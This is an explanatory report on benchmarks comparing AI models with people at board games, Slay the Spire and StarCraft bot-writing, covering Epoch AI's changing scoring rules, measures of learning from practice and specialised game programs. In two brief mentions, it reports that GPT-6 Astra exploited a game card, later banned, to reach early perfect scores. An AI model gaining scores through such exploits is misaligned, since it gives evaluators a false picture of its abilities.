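Epoch's refusals make sense if the aim is to measure a model as a customer would use it, but they are less convincing when the model's score is compared with a human's. Forcing an agent to reorganise its notes would help it with something people can partly do in their heads, and a person's memory is not suddenly reduced to a summary in the middle of a turn. If a model scores below people in the default test, it may be because it manages its memory poorly.

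The auditor also found the bug in the game engine that Epoch fixed on August 27. The human study had ended 12 days earlier, so all its participants played with the bug, while models tested since the fix have played without it.

### Which scores can be compared

Epoch AI has changed its method three times since the first version:

| Version | Start date in 2026 | Score for each run | Runs per model | Compaction limit |
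|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 1 | Average of the last fifth of the playthroughs | 1 to 3 | 250,000 tokens |
| 2 | July 27 | Better of the last two playthroughs | At least 10 | About 90% of the model's maximum |
| 3 | August 11 | Better of the last two playthroughs | 10 | Both limits, keeping the better result |
| 4 | September 22 | Better of the last two playthroughs | 5 | 250,000 tokens, or 90% of the maximum for Claude Fable models |

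Scores from version 1 are not comparable with later ones, because later versions take the better of two results, which raises an inconsistent player's score. If one player always completes 10 objectives and another is equally likely to complete 6 or 14, both average 10. Under the newer rule the first still scores 10, but the second averages 12, since it has a 75% chance of getting at least one 14. Version 1 scores are the ones without error bars on Epoch's charts.

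Versions 2 to 4 use the same scoring rule as the human study, but other conditions changed. Version 3 kept the better of two averages for each model, which tends to raise the model's score slightly because one average may be higher by luck. On August 21, Epoch revised the prompt to explain more clearly that the agent is responsible for discovering the 21 objectives. The human participants' instructions had already explained this better than the earlier prompt did. Version 4 also banned the card that GPT-6 Astra had exploited.

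The safest comparison is therefore between two models tested under version 4. Comparisons across versions 2, 3 and 4 are reasonable when the gap is large, but changes in compaction alone have moved some scores by up to three objectives, so a gap of one or two is weak evidence that one model plays better. Results from the human study are best compared with those from versions 2 to 4, although the people played before both the bug fix and the ban.

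Version 4 also added an optional setup in which one agent directs up to four others, each playing its own game. Epoch AI wanted to see whether the helpers would try more varied strategies than a model that keeps repeating the same one. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all practice is finished. Human players have no such team, so Epoch uses single-agent runs for its leaderboard.

### Learning from practice by late 2026

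The July finding was soon out of date. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Epoch AI began to see average scores above the human median and, occasionally, scores as good as the best person's.

Beating the median person and equalling the best person differ in difficulty. The first requires a model to play consistently well, because it is judged on its average over five runs. The second requires only one excellent run, which becomes more likely the more often the model plays. Astra's early perfect scores also relied on the card that Epoch has since banned.

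A model could beat the median person without learning anything if it started at a high level. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts a model's score in a run of two playthroughs from its score in a run of ten. With only two playthroughs, the model has no time to practise and must try to score as highly as it can at once. In July the difference between the two scores was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more.

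With only a few runs per model, some of these gains could be luck. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 objectives across runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6. A gain of 2 or 3 is then less than two standard errors from zero, while a gain of 5 is more than three.

A later analysis, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so models went from no visible learning to nearly human amounts of it within about five months. Opus 5.5 isn't on Ou's list even though it gained 5 objectives, possibly because that gain came from only one experimental setting. Epoch tests models with and without the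 banned card, and with one agent or several.

Epoch AI's internal analysis measures learning slightly differently for people and models. Nobody can erase a person's memory and have them start again, so Epoch AI subtracts a person's score in their first two playthroughs from their final one. But people knew that those early playthroughs did not count, so they could explore instead of aiming for a high score. Suppose a person and a model are equally good at every stage. Each would complete 6 objectives if they aimed for a high score from the beginning, 4 if they mainly explored, and 11 after practice. If the person explored first and the model aimed for a high score from the beginning, the person's learning score would be 11 − 4 = 7 and the model's would be 11 − 6 = 5.

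Epoch acknowledges that its method may inflate the human figure. But its researchers read records of the people's games and found nobody treating the early playthroughs as throwaway attempts, so any inflation is probably smaller than in this example. If the figure is inflated, models are even closer to people at learning than the comparison suggests.

The starting score also limits how high a learning score can be. A model that starts with 15 of 21 objectives can gain at most 6, while a person who starts with 3 can gain 18. As models' first attempts improve, their learning scores may fall even if they learn as well as before. Reporting the starting and final scores together would avoid this problem.

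Learning can show in how players choose their moves as well as in how often they win. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese digest of a study by Yingying Guo and four colleagues, describes an attempt to measure changes in those choices. In the study, 32 students played 709 games across three kinds of competitive game. They generally shifted from taking the largest immediate gain to planning further ahead. On the measures chosen for each kind of game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved.

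Guo and colleagues applied the same measures to four AI agents designed to improve themselves through experience. These agents improved only in short bursts. The researchers concluded that the agents reflected on their games but failed to turn their reflections into reusable behaviour. The students had changed their play after about ten games, roughly as much practice as Epoch allows. The study appeared in August 2026, before the models on Ou's list. Its agents resemble those in Epoch's July results, which wrote notes but kept playing as before.

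### Slay the Spire at two difficulties

*Slay the Spire*, a computer game in which players fight their way up a tower using a deck of cards, allows a different kind of comparison. Players add cards as they climb, and they start again from the bottom if their character dies. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported the first results from SpireClimb, another Epoch AI benchmark. A few months earlier, leading models could barely beat the game. By October 2026, they were winning more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting.

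The models have to click the right things on the screen, as people do, so a low score can come from poor vision as well as poor strategy. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% at the hardest difficulty, and the other models tested won almost none of their runs there. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

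Scores on Slay the Spire's base difficulty are nearly at the maximum, so they can no longer show how far ahead the best people are. The hardest setting shows a large gap, but the human figure is an estimate for top players. They have practised for far longer than the 13 people in Epoch's board game study, and most people who own the game would win much less often. Astra can therefore beat the median person at Earthborne Rangers and still be well behind the best people at Slay the Spire.

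*Slay the Spire* came out years before these models, so their training data contains plenty of advice about it. To check how much this advice helps, the researchers also tested the models on *Slay the Spire 2*, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, about twice its rate in the original. Mantell and Stewart point out that the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and the human results show how much this affects win rates.

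| Hardest setting | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's win rate | 17% | 35% |
| Top people's estimated win rate | 85% | about 95% |
| Astra's wins per loss | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Top people's wins per loss | 5.7 | 19 |

The best human players win about 28 times as many runs per loss as Astra in the original game and about 35 times as many in the sequel, but the gap in win rates shrinks from 68 percentage points to 60. Both human figures are rough, so it is hard to say whether Astra is closer to people in the newer game. But because the sequel is so recent, Astra's 35% win rate at its hardest setting is good evidence that it isn't relying only on remembered advice. The best players evidently carried their skill over from the first game to the second, and Astra probably did too.

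### Programs built for one game

Some programs built or trained for a single game are much closer to the best human players. Amber Eye, which plays Slay the Spire, won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest difficulty. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so its true win rate is probably between 84% and 96%. The top human players win an estimated 85% of runs, so Amber Eye is about as good as they are and may be better. Its result also shows that the general models lose mostly because they play poorly, since a better player can win most runs at this difficulty.

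Specialised programs have gone further in *Stratego*. Each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent their ranks, then tries to capture the enemy flag. There are about 1.4 × 10^33 ways to arrange one side's pieces, and a player learns an enemy piece's rank mainly by fighting it. The rules are short and clear, so almost all the difficulty comes from the hidden information.

Ataraxos, a Stratego program that Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented in November 2025, learned by playing against itself and looks ahead during a game. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

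Ataraxos can't read a rulebook, however, and it can't play Slay the Spire. If the publisher changed how one Stratego piece moved, Ataraxos's developers would have to change the program and probably retrain it, while a person could read the new rule and start playing. A general model may lose badly to Ataraxos at Stratego and still be more useful for an unfamiliar game. The general model's results should be compared with those of people learning from the same instructions, and Ataraxos's with those of champions who have spent years on one game.

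In StarSkirmish, a general model writes a specialised program that then plays *StarCraft* without the model's help. A score of 100 means that the model's bot is as strong as Stardust, a bot written by humans, so the score compares models with human programmers rather than human players. In October 2026, Astra's bot was struggling against Pluto, another human-written bot.

In the first published results from that contest, each model had an hour to write a bot, while people have often worked on leading StarCraft bots for months or years. A model that lost might still program better than most people would in the same hour. A score of 100 would not mean that a model had caught up with the best human players, because the strongest human-written bots have long been weaker than professional players.
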